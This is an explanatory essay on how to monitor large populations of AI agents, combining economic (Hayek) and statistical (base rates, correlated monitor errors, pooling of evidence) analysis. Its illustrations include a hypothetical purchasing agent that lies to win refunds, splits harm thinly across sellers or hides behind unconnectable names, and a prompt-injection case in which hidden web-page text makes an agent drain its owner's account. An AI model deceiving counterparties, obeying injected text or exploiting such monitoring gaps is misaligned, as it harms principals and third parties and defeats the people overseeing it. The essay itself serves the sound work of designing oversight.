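# Central and distributed monitoring of large populations of AI agents

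## What there is to watch, and who can see it

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions on someone's behalf, such as buying goods, running code or making phone calls. Researchers have built agents for decades, but the older ones each did a narrow job. Most recent agents run on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and people use them for very different kinds of work. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots on the grounds that agents interact directly with the world, for example with a flight-booking website, while chatbots interact only with their users. Agents do this by sending commands, known as "tool calls", to other software.

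When many agents act for different owners, someone has to notice the ones that do harm. A central monitor is one body or system that gathers records of many agents' actions and judges them together, such as a company that scans the traffic of every agent running on its model. The alternative is distributed monitoring, in which many separate observers, such as sellers, banks and insurers, each see and judge only the dealings near them. They work from local signals, which are evidence of conduct that arises where the agent acts, such as a complaint, a declined transfer, a raised premium or a rating.

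The principal is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. The counterparty is whoever deals with the agent, such as a seller, a website, a bank, a person or another agent. An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own user, tools and history, so catching one instance cheating does not show that the others cheat. Chan and colleagues compare instances to separate running copies of a program, and they keep the term because two instances of the same model can have different users and behave differently, and so deserve different treatment.

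### Why people cannot review every action

OpenAI said in late September 2026 that ChatGPT Work and its agent tool Codex had more than 35 million weekly users, according to the Chinese technology news report *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (IT之家, 2026). The June figure in OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) was 5 million, but it covered only Codex, so the two numbers do not give a growth rate. User counts also understate the number of agent instances. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found from OpenAI's usage data that more than a tenth of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. Agents are also increasingly used to change things as well as look them up. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that tools for editing files, running code or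 moving money rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use between November 2024 and February 2026.

If the agents of each of those 35 million users took only twenty actions a week that were worth reviewing, that would make 700 million actions a week. A reviewer who spent thirty seconds on each and worked forty hours a week would get through 4,800, so reviewing the actions from this one company's products would take about 146,000 people.

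*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) suggests that users often fail to stop dangerous actions by their own agents. Claude Code is a programming agent from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It used to ask for permission before each action unless the user changed the setting. Users approve 97% of these requests, but that figure alone proves little because most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for what they took to be an ordinary coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

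The testers were paid and worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the result to support a change to its own product, so the exact rate may not apply to people doing their own work. These limitations less easily explain the decline with repetition. Users do object when the question is larger and rarer, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. People can supervise a few important decisions, but software has to do most of the routine monitoring. In the experiment with the paid testers, an automatic classifier, a second program that passes or blocks each tool call, stopped 89% of the dangerous commands.

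### One purchasing agent and its observers

Suppose the owner of a bicycle repair shop with six staff sets up a purchasing agent, gives it a company card and an email account, and tells it to keep the shelves stocked within a monthly budget. The agent compares prices, writes to sellers, places orders, pays, and asks for refunds when something arrives broken. It runs on a model that the shop rents from a developer. Most of the growth in agent use has so far been in larger firms. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 22% of respondents from smaller organisations said they were scaling up agents, the same share as a year before, compared with 40% from organisations with revenues above a billion dollars. But the gaps between observers are easy to see in a small firm, because it has no compliance department to fill them.

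The model's developer holds the most detailed record. At each step the shop's software sends the developer's servers the owner's instructions and the conversation so far, and the model returns its reasoning and its next tool call, such as searching a site, sending an email or submitting an order. But the developer may not see what happens afterwards. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis that drew on 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, reports that Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades that agents ordered ever took place, or whether a human later checked the work. Anthropic also had no reliable way to join separate requests into one session, so a refund claim on Monday and another on Tuesday might appear in its records as two unrelated events.

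A developer sees far more when customers use its own product. Anthropic could follow Claude Code's work from start to finish, but could not do this for agents that customers had built themselves. Privacy rules also limit what a developer can see. In that analysis, Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying records and relied on Claude to classify them. They also left out any cluster of activity with too few customers behind it, so a fraud practised by only three repair shops would not appear in the statistics.

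The shop's owner is the only observer who knows what they wanted from the agent. They also have the parcels, the invoices, the card statement and, if someone kept them, the agent's logs, so nobody is better placed to spot an order for forty chains when four would do. They are much less likely to notice wrongdoing that saves the shop money, because while the refunds keep arriving they have little reason to read the emails that won them.

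The company that runs the card network sees the amount, time, merchant and any disputed charge for all the shop's card purchases, from any seller, and for those of millions of other buyers. But it usually does not learn what the parcel contained or what the agent wrote to get it.

Each seller knows its own dealings with the agent. It has the emails and the order, and it can open the box when the "broken" chain comes back. It may not know that a machine wrote the emails, and it cannot tell that the same instance told other sellers the same story. Chan and colleagues explain why the usual identifiers do not help. The login tokens that websites use to recognise a returning agent work for only one service at a time, and internet addresses change and can belong to several users at once.

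An agent can also harm people who never dealt with it. Suppose the agent picks cheap brake pads to save money, though they lack a safety certificate. The shop fits them, and a cyclist's brakes fail and injure a pedestrian. The pedestrian has excellent evidence of the injury but almost no evidence of what caused it.

So several parties often hold the evidence of a single wrong. If the agent lies about a broken chain, the developer may have the reasoning that led to the lie, while the seller has the intact chain. Srikumar and Nguyen make the same point about a bank whose agents check the identities and credit histories of new clients. Even if the bank pays to log every step, they write, different actors hold the data and do not share it.

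### Noticing, attributing, judging and responding

Monitoring covers four tasks: noticing that something is amiss, attributing the act first to an agent instance and then to a person or company, judging whether the act was wrong, and responding by refusing business, reversing a payment or shutting the agent down. A system can be good at one of these and very bad at another. Chan and colleagues treat attribution as one function and detection and remedy together as another, but separating detection from remedy makes monitors easier to compare.

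Each task can happen close to the dealing or in one central place. For the false refund claims of the repair shop's agent, the options look like this:

| Task | Local version | Central version |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A seller opens the returned box and finds an intact chain | The card network spots a buyer with far more refunds than similar shops |
| Attributing | The seller matches the email address to a customer account | A shared register connects the agent instance to the shop's owner |
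| Judging | The seller applies its own returns policy | A disputes body applies one rule to every case |
| Responding | The seller takes no more orders from the shop | The developer cuts off the agent's access to the model |

A design can combine choices from both columns. Road traffic enforcement has done this for a century. A bystander notes the number plate of a car that drives away from a collision, a national register connects the plate to an owner, and a local court decides what follows. Each of the four tasks can be central or distributed, which gives sixteen combinations, so showing that central monitors are better at noticing does not establish who should judge.

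Agents make attribution unusually hard. As Chan and colleagues observe, an agent can split a harmful job among sub-agents so that no single one appears to do much. They propose identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to a legal person who can answer for them, and compare it to a number plate. The link need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the person's name and release it only on good grounds, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. Identifiers for agent instances would also help tie sub-agents to the agent that created them.

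Judging is difficult for a different reason. The same act can be acceptable or not depending on facts outside the record. When the repair shop's agent tells a seller that it has a cheaper offer elsewhere, the message alone doesn't show whether the agent is bargaining honestly or lying. Srikumar and Nguyen give a more serious example from their bank. When software flags an agent's decision about a client, a reviewer must still work out whether the decision was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of banking as well as skill in sorting alerts.

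### From silos to full pooling

Observers can also share more or less of what they know, so there is a range of options between central and distributed monitoring. Siloed monitoring is at one end of this range. Each observer shares nothing with the others, so every seller has to learn about the shop's agent from scratch, at its own expense.

Sellers can also share their conclusions by posting ratings to a reputation system, a record of past conduct that others consult before they deal with an agent. The next seller then learns that an earlier one was unhappy with the agent, but not always why.

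Sellers can instead share a detection model. In federated learning, several parties train one model together by exchanging model updates, which are adjustments to the numbers inside it, without sharing their raw data. Each seller gets a detector trained on frauds against other sellers as well as its own. But it still won't know that a customer made the same claim to another seller yesterday, because the records that would show the match aren't shared.

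Hybrids get around this by sharing some of the records. Each seller might screen its own refund claims and forward only the suspicious ones to a common body, which looks for matches. That works as long as each claim looks suspicious on its own. With full pooling, every seller hands over all its records, and a central monitor can compare any record with any other. This costs more to run and puts every customer's purchases in one place, where a leak or a bad rule affects everyone.

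Even if all sellers pooled their records, those records would contain nothing about what the owner asked for or how the model reasoned. Pooling among observers of the same kind covers more purchases, but observers of different kinds have to share records to link the intention behind a purchase to its outcome. A developer, a card network and a seller have less in common than two sellers do.

### Four kinds of harm

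Which arrangement works best depends on the harm in question, and four kinds come up repeatedly.

The simplest case is harm to the counterparty. The agent orders $900 worth of wheels, receives them, and then disputes the card charge, claiming they never arrived. The local signal is strong because the loss falls on one seller, who knows which order it was and has lost enough money to pursue it.

Harm can also be spread thinly over many counterparties. The agent tells each of 300 sellers that a part arrived scratched and asks for $4 back. The shop collects $1,200. No seller will spend an hour disputing $4, and none can be sure that its own part was not scratched. A single claim gives almost no sign of wrongdoing, and the sellers cannot see the pattern that would reveal it unless they share information in some form.

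Harm to outsiders is a different problem because both parties to the deal may be satisfied. The seller of the uncertified brake pads made a sale and the shop saved money, so neither has a reason to complain, and a rating system based on their opinions would record a success. Detecting this kind of harm requires either a way for people outside the deal to report it or a rule about the product itself.

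The last kind, sudden irreversible harm, is defined by its timing and can fall on anyone, including the principal. For example, hidden text on a web page instructs visiting agents to send money to a stranger (prompt injection), and the repair shop's agent obeys and empties the account. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from a non-profit, classes payments, deleted data and sent messages as irreversible. In Anthropic's analysis of tool calls, Claude classified 0.8% as irreversible, which is still about 8,000 actions in that sample. A complaint the next morning or a central analysis that runs overnight comes too late to prevent such harm. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

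## Economic theory: Hayek's argument from dispersed knowledge

Economists have argued for a century about whether decisions should be made by a central body or by the people closest to the facts. The argument began over economic planning, when Ludwig von Mises wrote in 1920 that a socialist state could not run an economy efficiently because, without private ownership, factories and machines would have no real market prices. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board with enough information could set prices itself, and Lange proposed correcting them by trial and error when goods ran short or piled up. Friedrich Hayek answered in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no board could ever have that information. He wrote nothing there about catching wrongdoers, but his essay is the natural starting point for arguing that the people who deal with AI agents should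 also judge them.

### Hayek's essay

Hayek wrote that knowledge of people's wants and of the means available to meet them is scattered among separate people, in pieces that are incomplete and often contradict each other. If a single mind had all of it, finding the best use of those means would be an exercise in logic. Because none does, whether central or decentralized planning works better depends on which makes fuller use of what people know, and the answer differs from one kind of knowledge to another. Hayek accepted that a committee of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he cared more about knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers, using knowledge that goes out of date almost at once.

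Hayek gave two reasons why a planning board could not collect such knowledge. First, circumstances change too quickly. Even a large factory keeps running only because people make small adjustments every day, such as turning to a second supplier when the first fails to deliver, and a board that had to gather all the facts before giving orders would always be behind. Second, the board would work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in place or quality, and those differences may determine the right decision. Planners would therefore have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

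The man on the spot also knows too little, because he cannot see the rest of the economy. Hayek's solution was the price system. If a source of tin is lost, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it. Hardly any of them know which happened, and Hayek stressed that they do not need to. He compared prices to a telecommunications system that passes on only the essential information, and only to those it concerns. His case for local decisions therefore depends on local people having an easy way to learn what others know.

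### The argument applied to monitoring

Applied to AI agents, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether an agent's act is wrong depends on particular facts about the dealing.
2. Nobody can send those facts to a central monitor in time, or in some cases at all.
3. Whoever has the facts should judge.
4. So the people on the spot should judge.

The example of the bicycle repair shop's purchasing agent gives the first premise considerable support. An order for forty chains looks like a mistake for a shop with six staff, unless the owner has just agreed to service a courier firm's fleet. An email claiming that a part arrived scratched is honest or fraudulent depending on whether the part is scratched. But some acts look wrong even to an observer with little local knowledge. If the agent obeys hidden text on a web page and sends the shop's whole balance to a stranger, it is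 hard to think of a local fact that would excuse it. And if the agent's logged reasoning notes that the part is intact and then plans the claim anyway, an observer can tell from the log that the claim is fraudulent, without inspecting the part.

The second premise covers several different obstacles. A seller can photograph the returned chain and send the picture to a central body tomorrow, so the only obstacles there are cost and delay. The owner could have included their loyalty to a supplier who once opened on a Sunday for them in the agent's instructions, if they had thought of it. An experienced mechanic may never be able to put their feel for bad brake pads into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called this tacit knowledge, and Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* quotes his remark that "we can know more than we can tell". Phones and cheap storage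 have greatly reduced cost and delay, but they have helped much less with tacit knowledge.

The third premise is the weakest. No seller can see the pattern behind the $4 refund claims, however carefully it examines its own part, so someone has to bring the claims together. The buyer and the seller of the uncertified brake pads have the facts but no reason to object. The person on the spot may also have a stake in the answer, as when a seller must decide whether its own part was scratched.

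*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), which extends Hayek's account to moral knowledge, separates his diagnosis that knowledge is dispersed from his claim about institutions. This distinction is useful here because one can accept that knowledge of an agent's conduct is spread across many people and still want a central body to collect some of it, or to make decisions based on what those people report.

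### Wrongdoers and missing prices

Early applications of Hayek's ideas to computing mostly kept to his own subject, the allocation of resources. Caton (2025), in *Hayek and the Machines*, recalls that Miller and Drexler drew on Hayek in 1988 to design markets in which programs compete for computing resources. Catching wrongdoers is different, because knowledge of misconduct does not spread through ordinary trade as knowledge of scarce tin does. The shipper earns money by using what he knows, and his dealings help to move freight rates, from which others learn. The fraudster is also a man on the spot, and usually the best-informed one, but he earns money by keeping quiet, so somebody has to go looking for what he knows.

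Misconduct has no obvious price. The nearest equivalents are ratings, insurance premiums and deposits, which an agent or its principal forfeits if misconduct is established. Suppose an insurer doubles the premium on a repair shop's agent. A seller who learns of this can ask for payment in advance without knowing which refund claims worried the insurer, much as the manufacturers in Hayek's example use less tin when its price rises, without knowing why. The higher premium is enough to justify caution, but punishment or repair requires someone to find out whether the agent lied or the courier dropped the box. A rating is also easier to fake than the price of tin, which depends on people paying real money.

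Agents do seem to need prices for the kind of coordination Hayek described. On her blog Knowledge Problem, the economist Lynne Kiesling describes a simulation by Imas and Krishnan in which universal use of agents cut welfare by 88% through congestion. Adding a price mechanism recovered most of the gains. But congestion occurs when too many users want the same thing, and a higher price directly reduces demand. The simulation gives no evidence that a price would expose a false refund claim.

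### What the logs change

The most serious objection to applying Hayek's argument to AI agents is probably that a central monitor can work from the agents' own logs, while Hayek's planning board had to work from statistics. His criticism that statistics lump unlike things together mostly does not apply to a log that keeps every email, price and tool call, and language models can now read such logs in bulk.

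The move to text also removes some tacit evidence altogether. Cosmos Institute, an organisation that trains technologists in philosophy, gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong with a borrower from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and small differences from earlier meetings, though she could not list these cues afterwards. This is a good example of local detection, but a seller who gets an email from the repair shop's agent cannot see posture or hear speech. A central monitor would see the same words as the seller, so the seller's advantage shrinks to what it knows from elsewhere, including the contents of the box.

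Those contents are an advantage because logs leave things out. Cosmos Institute points out that someone always decides what to record. A record of a loan meeting, for example, might include the transcript and the financial figures but not the handshake. An agent's log covers what passes through software and does not track the parcel itself.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) raises a different doubt about full observation. Language models hold information in internal representations, and according to the paper, it is plausible that agents will acquire knowledge that nobody can see or interpret from the model's parameters. This is a fair objection to expecting logs to reveal everything, but it does little to support local monitoring, because a local observer such as a seller of bicycle parts has even less access to the model's internals than its developer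 does.

A central monitor may also be denied access to an agent's log. ARIA, a British research funding agency, imagines a world of many agents that each hold their owner's private information. The repair shop's log would contain its profit margins and the highest price it will pay for a wheel. A central monitor could easily read this information, but the owner may refuse to share it, or the law may forbid sharing it. In Hayek's account, the barrier was the nature of the knowledge, whereas here it is often a lack of permission, which a contract or statute can change.

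### Whether AI dissolves the knowledge problem

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) makes the fullest case that AI weakens Hayek's conclusion. Its model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. Each party puts in effort that no contract can specify in advance, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They then share the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could have joined. A manager who owns the café can fall back on running it alone, so has more reason to put in effort. A headquarters that owns both cafés can coordinate them.

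Whether central ownership is better depends on λ, the factor by which joint direction multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α, the share (from 0 to 1) of the uncoordinated return that the manager could get without headquarters. Central ownership is better whenever λ > 1 + 3α, and it can also be better below that threshold.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig represent Hayek's position by assuming that only the manager can hold certain local knowledge and that the café is useless without it. Headquarters would then gain nothing from owning the premises, while the managers would lose their fallback, so local ownership is always better. AI changes this result by making local knowledge transferable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that Walmart's analysts, with detailed data from the tills, may now know more about local demand than a shopkeeper does.

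The other limit is attention. If headquarters can process only K of N local businesses, and the businesses are alike, the condition becomes:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 300 businesses, an α of one half and a headquarters that can process 30 of the businesses, coordination has to multiply returns by about 15 before the condition guarantees that central ownership is better. If headquarters can process all 300, the required factor is about 1.5. Better AI raises K, which lowers the required factor.

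The model is about ownership and effort, so it is only a rough guide to monitoring. In monitoring, α would be how well a seller can judge alone, and λ would be the gain from examining many sellers' records together. A seller can judge the dispute over $900 worth of wheels well alone, and other sellers' records may add little. The $4 claims are hard for a seller to judge alone, and other sellers' records add much more. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig count fraud detection among the fields in which machines find patterns that people could not feasibly list.

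Their evidence is weaker than their theory. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a central computer system to tell shops when to mix dough and when to hand out samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987. The four largest firms' share of American retail rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Most of that rise happened before capable language models existed, and mergers explain some of it. Staff at a retail headquarters also learn of their mistakes quickly, because unsold biscuits show up in that evening's figures, whereas a monitor that misses a fraud may never find out.

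Several writers reply that computing power was never the difficulty. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, grants that AI eases problems of information but denies that it can supply contextual knowledge, which includes tacit knowledge and knowledge that arises only when people act in a particular setting. Cosmos Institute illustrates this with the Sony Walkman, which succeeded although the company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that abolishing markets removes the entrepreneurs who discover such things, and that no AI system can replace them.

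These replies are stronger against planners than against monitors, because judging a past act usually means finding a fact that already exists. The chain was either intact or broken before anyone asked, whereas nobody could look up the demand for the Walkman before it existed. Predictions that a skill will stay tacit also have a mixed record. Polanyi thought that theory could never replace a driver's skill. Cosmos Institute concedes that cars now drive themselves, though it regards reading human intentions as a different kind of task.

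*The Future Worth Building Is Human*, a 2026 statement by the AI company Thinking Machines, offers a more usable distinction. It also attributes the failure of planning to the nature of knowledge rather than a lack of intelligence, a view that suits a company that wants customers to train their own models. But it makes exceptions for cases such as chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and expressible and no relevant knowledge is hidden. Some monitoring fits that description. A rule that no agent may send money to an account on a fraud list is easy to state, and the payment record contains everything needed to apply it. An instruction to "buy decent brake pads" does not fit, because "decent" is hard to define and the purchase record may not show whether the pads qualify.

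Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the chapter, reverses the argument by pointing out that headquarters has tacit knowledge too. In a franchise, the manual often already covers the local routines, while the skill in marketing and supply chains is at headquarters, and AI could give franchisees that skill. By the same reasoning, software could give a small parts seller much of the expertise of a card network's fraud analysts, but not the network's records. This kind of AI therefore helps with the wheels but makes little difference to the $4 claims.

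A direct test would help, but it is hard to build. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares central and decentralised planning in simulation, but notes that its planner receives the production data at the start, so it does not test whether a planner could discover them. A test of a central monitor has the same flaw if the monitor starts with complete records, because the result shows how well it uses them and not whether it could have obtained them. Real banks, for instance, know things about their customers that a pool of payment records would leave out.

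### Who runs the centre

In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu regards "AI socialism" as a superficial challenge to Hayek because even a planner with perfect data would hold dangerous power. In his account, Stalin had enough information and used it to extract grain, so the starvation of five million Ukrainians was not the result of miscalculation. An accurate central monitor could likewise abuse its position, for example by studying the purchases of its owner's competitors.

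Acemoglu finds a deeper challenge in the AI companies themselves, whose business is to centralise information. The developer of the repair shop's model already receives such records, and would still have them if nobody set up a central monitor. Acemoglu still wants decentralisation but thinks regulation may be necessary to preserve it, whereas people have usually cited Hayek against regulation. Goldfarb expects competition between models to limit the developers' power. Competition would help less if most people chose the same model. Three hundred sellers who all ask one model whether a refund email looks honest share its blind spots, so their judgments are not fully independent.

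### The owner's own knowledge

Delegation also changes what the person on the spot knows. Kiesling, writing on Knowledge Problem about a paper with Brennan McDavid and David Chassin, describes a household whose agent buys electricity and charges the car overnight. The family wakes to a lower bill and wonders what the agent did and why. She argues that agents move the knowledge problem into the relationship between principal and agent. People often cannot state their preferences fully in advance and discover some of them only when they see a result they dislike.

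If the purchasing agent saves 3% by dropping the supplier who opened on a Sunday, the owner may realise only then that they mind. Nothing in the order log would look wrong, and the new seller would have no reason to object. Only the owner can judge the decision, and only afterwards. The more the agent handles, the less the owner learns about suppliers. The owner could keep learning by watching every step, but that would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

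Brunnermeier (2026), in a paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole symposium, warns of another imbalance, in which agents can learn how people think but people may be unable to understand or predict the agents. A seller with twenty years of haggling experience may be good at spotting a human buyer's bluff but poor at spotting a machine's. Being close to a transaction is therefore less of an advantage when the other party is so hard to understand.

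### When local judgement has the advantage

Hayek's argument favours local judgement when identifying a wrong depends on facts outside the log and one observer can establish those facts from a single transaction. That observer must be the person with access to the relevant facts, such as the seller who has the box when a chain is broken, or the owner when a change of supplier is unwanted. The observer also needs a reason to look and enough time to act. An observer who gains from one answer, as the seller does in a refund dispute, should supply the evidence, and someone else should be able to overrule them.

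The case for local monitoring is stronger when agents do something new. Hayek thought that economic problems arise only because things change, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that local decisions may do better in turbulent periods. When an agent tries a new kind of refund fraud, the first seller to open a box can recognise it before any central classifier has an example to learn from. Once sellers have described the fraud and its traces appear in the logs, a central monitor can look for it everywhere, and the first seller loses most of their advantage in detecting that fraud.

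## Statistical theory: when pooling observations helps

A monitor that looks for rare misconduct will mostly flag innocent behaviour unless its false alarms are rarer still. Suppose a developer's servers handle 1,000,000 agent sessions a day, of which 100, or one in 10,000, are harmful. An automatic check has 90% recall, meaning it flags 90 of the harmful sessions. Its false positive rate is 1%, so it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless sessions. The check's precision, the share of flagged sessions that are harmful, is therefore 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9%.

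A session that the check passes is almost certainly harmless, since only 10 of those 989,911 sessions are harmful. Reviewing every alarm for thirty seconds would take 84 hours of work a day, which a large company could staff, but the reviewers would see 111 harmless sessions for every harmful one. Their attention would probably fade, much as Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands after dozens of routine requests.

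Computer security had this problem long before AI agents. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small office network that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. Cutting recall from 100% to 70% lowers that share only to 58%, so false positives affect it far more than missed intrusions do. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms would be genuine.

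Axelsson compared these requirements with published test results. Anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual, had false positive rates at least ten times too high. Some signature detectors, which look for known attacks, came close to the target, but detection rates in the largest test fell sharply for new attacks. He had no experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, but studies of power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most operators would lose faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false.

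One response is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies that set a waiting time instead of acting on every signal or ignoring them all. Waiting suits a slow refund fraud, but not an agent that is about to empty its owner's account.

A second check also helps. Suppose it has the same 90% recall and 1% false positive rate as the first, and its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Of the 10,089 flagged sessions, it keeps 81 harmful ones and about 100 harmless ones, so precision rises from 0.9% to 45%, while recall falls from 90% to 81%. The second check can be slow and expensive because it reads only 1% of the traffic, which is one reason AI developers check sessions in tiers.

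### Monitors that make the same mistakes

The jump to 45% depends on the two checks making independent errors. If the second check is a copy of the first, with the same instructions and the same log, it will flag the same 90 harmful sessions and the same 9,999 harmless ones, and precision will stay at 0.9%. Adding more copies would let a developer check more sessions, but it would not raise precision.

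Most pairs of monitors fall somewhere between independent and identical. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the standard formula. If two checkers have error rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability that both err on the same case is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge whether claims were true. When they read the verdicts from the models' internal activations with a simple classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Applying those correlations to both kinds of error in the session example gives these results:

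| Correlation between the two checks' errors | Harmful sessions flagged by both | Harmless sessions flagged by both | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 81 | 199 | 29% |
| 0.26 (different families) | 83 | 2,674 | 3.0% |
| 0.36 (same family) | 84 | 3,664 | 2.2% |
| 1 (identical) | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Judging claims differs from monitoring sessions, and the errors of two checks that are each wrong on 1% of harmless cases may correlate differently from those of models that err far more often. But the table shows that even a small correlation removes most of the benefit. A correlation of 0.01 doubles the number of harmless cases that both checks flag.

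Gorbett and colleagues conclude that a second checker's accuracy matters more than its family, because correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors in their tests. Correlation accounts for a larger share when errors are rarer. At a false positive rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.26, it accounts for 96% of the shared false alarms. In that case a developer would gain a great deal from an independent checker, but a checker from another company may not be independent.

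*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers, so better models will not necessarily make more independent errors.

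A different kind of checker may not be independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two "decision models" from separate vendors as graders. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and passing cases from one kind of judge to the other helped little. Adding many judges has a similar limit. Gorbett and colleagues cite Kohli's finding that a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

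Shared errors are also hard to find because they produce no disagreement between monitors. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial test that needs no answer key, in which both monitors judge whether one number is larger than another and, separately, whether it is smaller. If both monitors accept both statements, they must share an error, because the statements contradict each other. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error.

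Using different evidence is probably the most dependable way to get independent errors. A classifier reading a refund email may mistake a clumsy but honest message for a lie, while a seller inspecting the returned item may misjudge a hairline crack. These mistakes are mostly unrelated, whereas two models reading the same email can both be misled by the same phrase.

### Adding up weak evidence

The $4 refund claims of the bicycle repair shop's agent show what pooling can add. Suppose one purchasing agent in 10,000 makes false claims. Some parts arrive damaged, so even an honest agent asks for a refund on one order in ten, while a dishonest agent asks on two in ten. A dishonest agent is therefore twice as likely as an honest one to make a claim on any given order, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio of 2.

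Bayes' rule gives the effect of such evidence. The odds that the agent is a wrongdoer after an observation are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Before any claim, they are 1 to 9,999. One claim makes them 2 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.02%, and the seller would be right to pay. Thirteen other sellers with one claim each would reach the same conclusion. But if one observer sees all fourteen claims and they are independent, it can multiply the ratios:

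(1/9,999) × 2¹⁴ = 16,384/9,999

That is a probability of about 62%, which no seller could have reached from its own records.

A single decisive fact can have as large an effect. Suppose a seller opens the box with the "broken" chain and finds an intact one, which is 20,000 times as likely with a wrongdoer as with an honest agent. After this one observation, the odds that the agent is a wrongdoer are 20,000 to 9,999, a probability of about 67%. The remaining third is the probability of an honest mistake, such as the shop sending back the wrong chain.

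The pooled figure of 62% is correct only if the agent made its fourteen claims in fourteen orders. Orders without a claim are also evidence, because honest agents have slightly more of them. Each has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, so if the agent made fourteen claims in seventy orders, the probability that it is dishonest is only 0.2%. A dishonest agent that claims on one order in five would typically reach 62% after about 220 orders. A central monitor that collects only complaints will therefore tend to suspect busy agents. It should also collect records of orders without claims, which sellers have little reason to send.

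Adding up the evidence from separate claims can also mislead when the claims share a cause. If the shop's courier throws boxes around, an honest agent will make many claims, and after the first few, each new one is better evidence about the courier than about the agent. Pooling also requires knowing that all the claims came from the same agent. If the agent used fourteen names that nobody could connect, each name would have one claim and a probability of 0.02%. Because the size of the gain depends on these conditions, it has to be measured, and experiments on money laundering have directly compared pooled with separate detection.

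### Full records and summaries

If the sellers send a central monitor summaries, it loses information or at best breaks even. The data-processing inequality in information theory states this precisely. Let X be whether the agent is a wrongdoer, Y the full records and Z a summary that someone makes from Y alone. Then:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Sorting, scoring or compressing the records cannot add evidence that they did not contain.

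The mathematician David Blackwell proved a related result about decisions in the early 1950s. Someone who sees the full data can do at least as well as someone who sees a degraded version, whatever the decision and however serious each possible mistake, because they can produce the degraded version themselves and act on that. So a centre that had all the raw data and used it well could never do worse than one that received only summaries.

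This removes one argument for local monitoring, that local judgements are inherently better than central judgements made from the same facts. The case must instead rest on data that cannot be moved, cost and delay, the incentives of the people who hold the data, or distrust of whoever runs the centre.

The inequality also assumes that the same records exist whoever does the monitoring. If the repair shop's owner turns off the agent's logging to keep the shop's margins private, the centre has less data than a trusted local observer would have had. The condition that the centre uses its data well is also demanding. A centre that receives every email but can read only one in fifty may do worse than sellers who each read their own.

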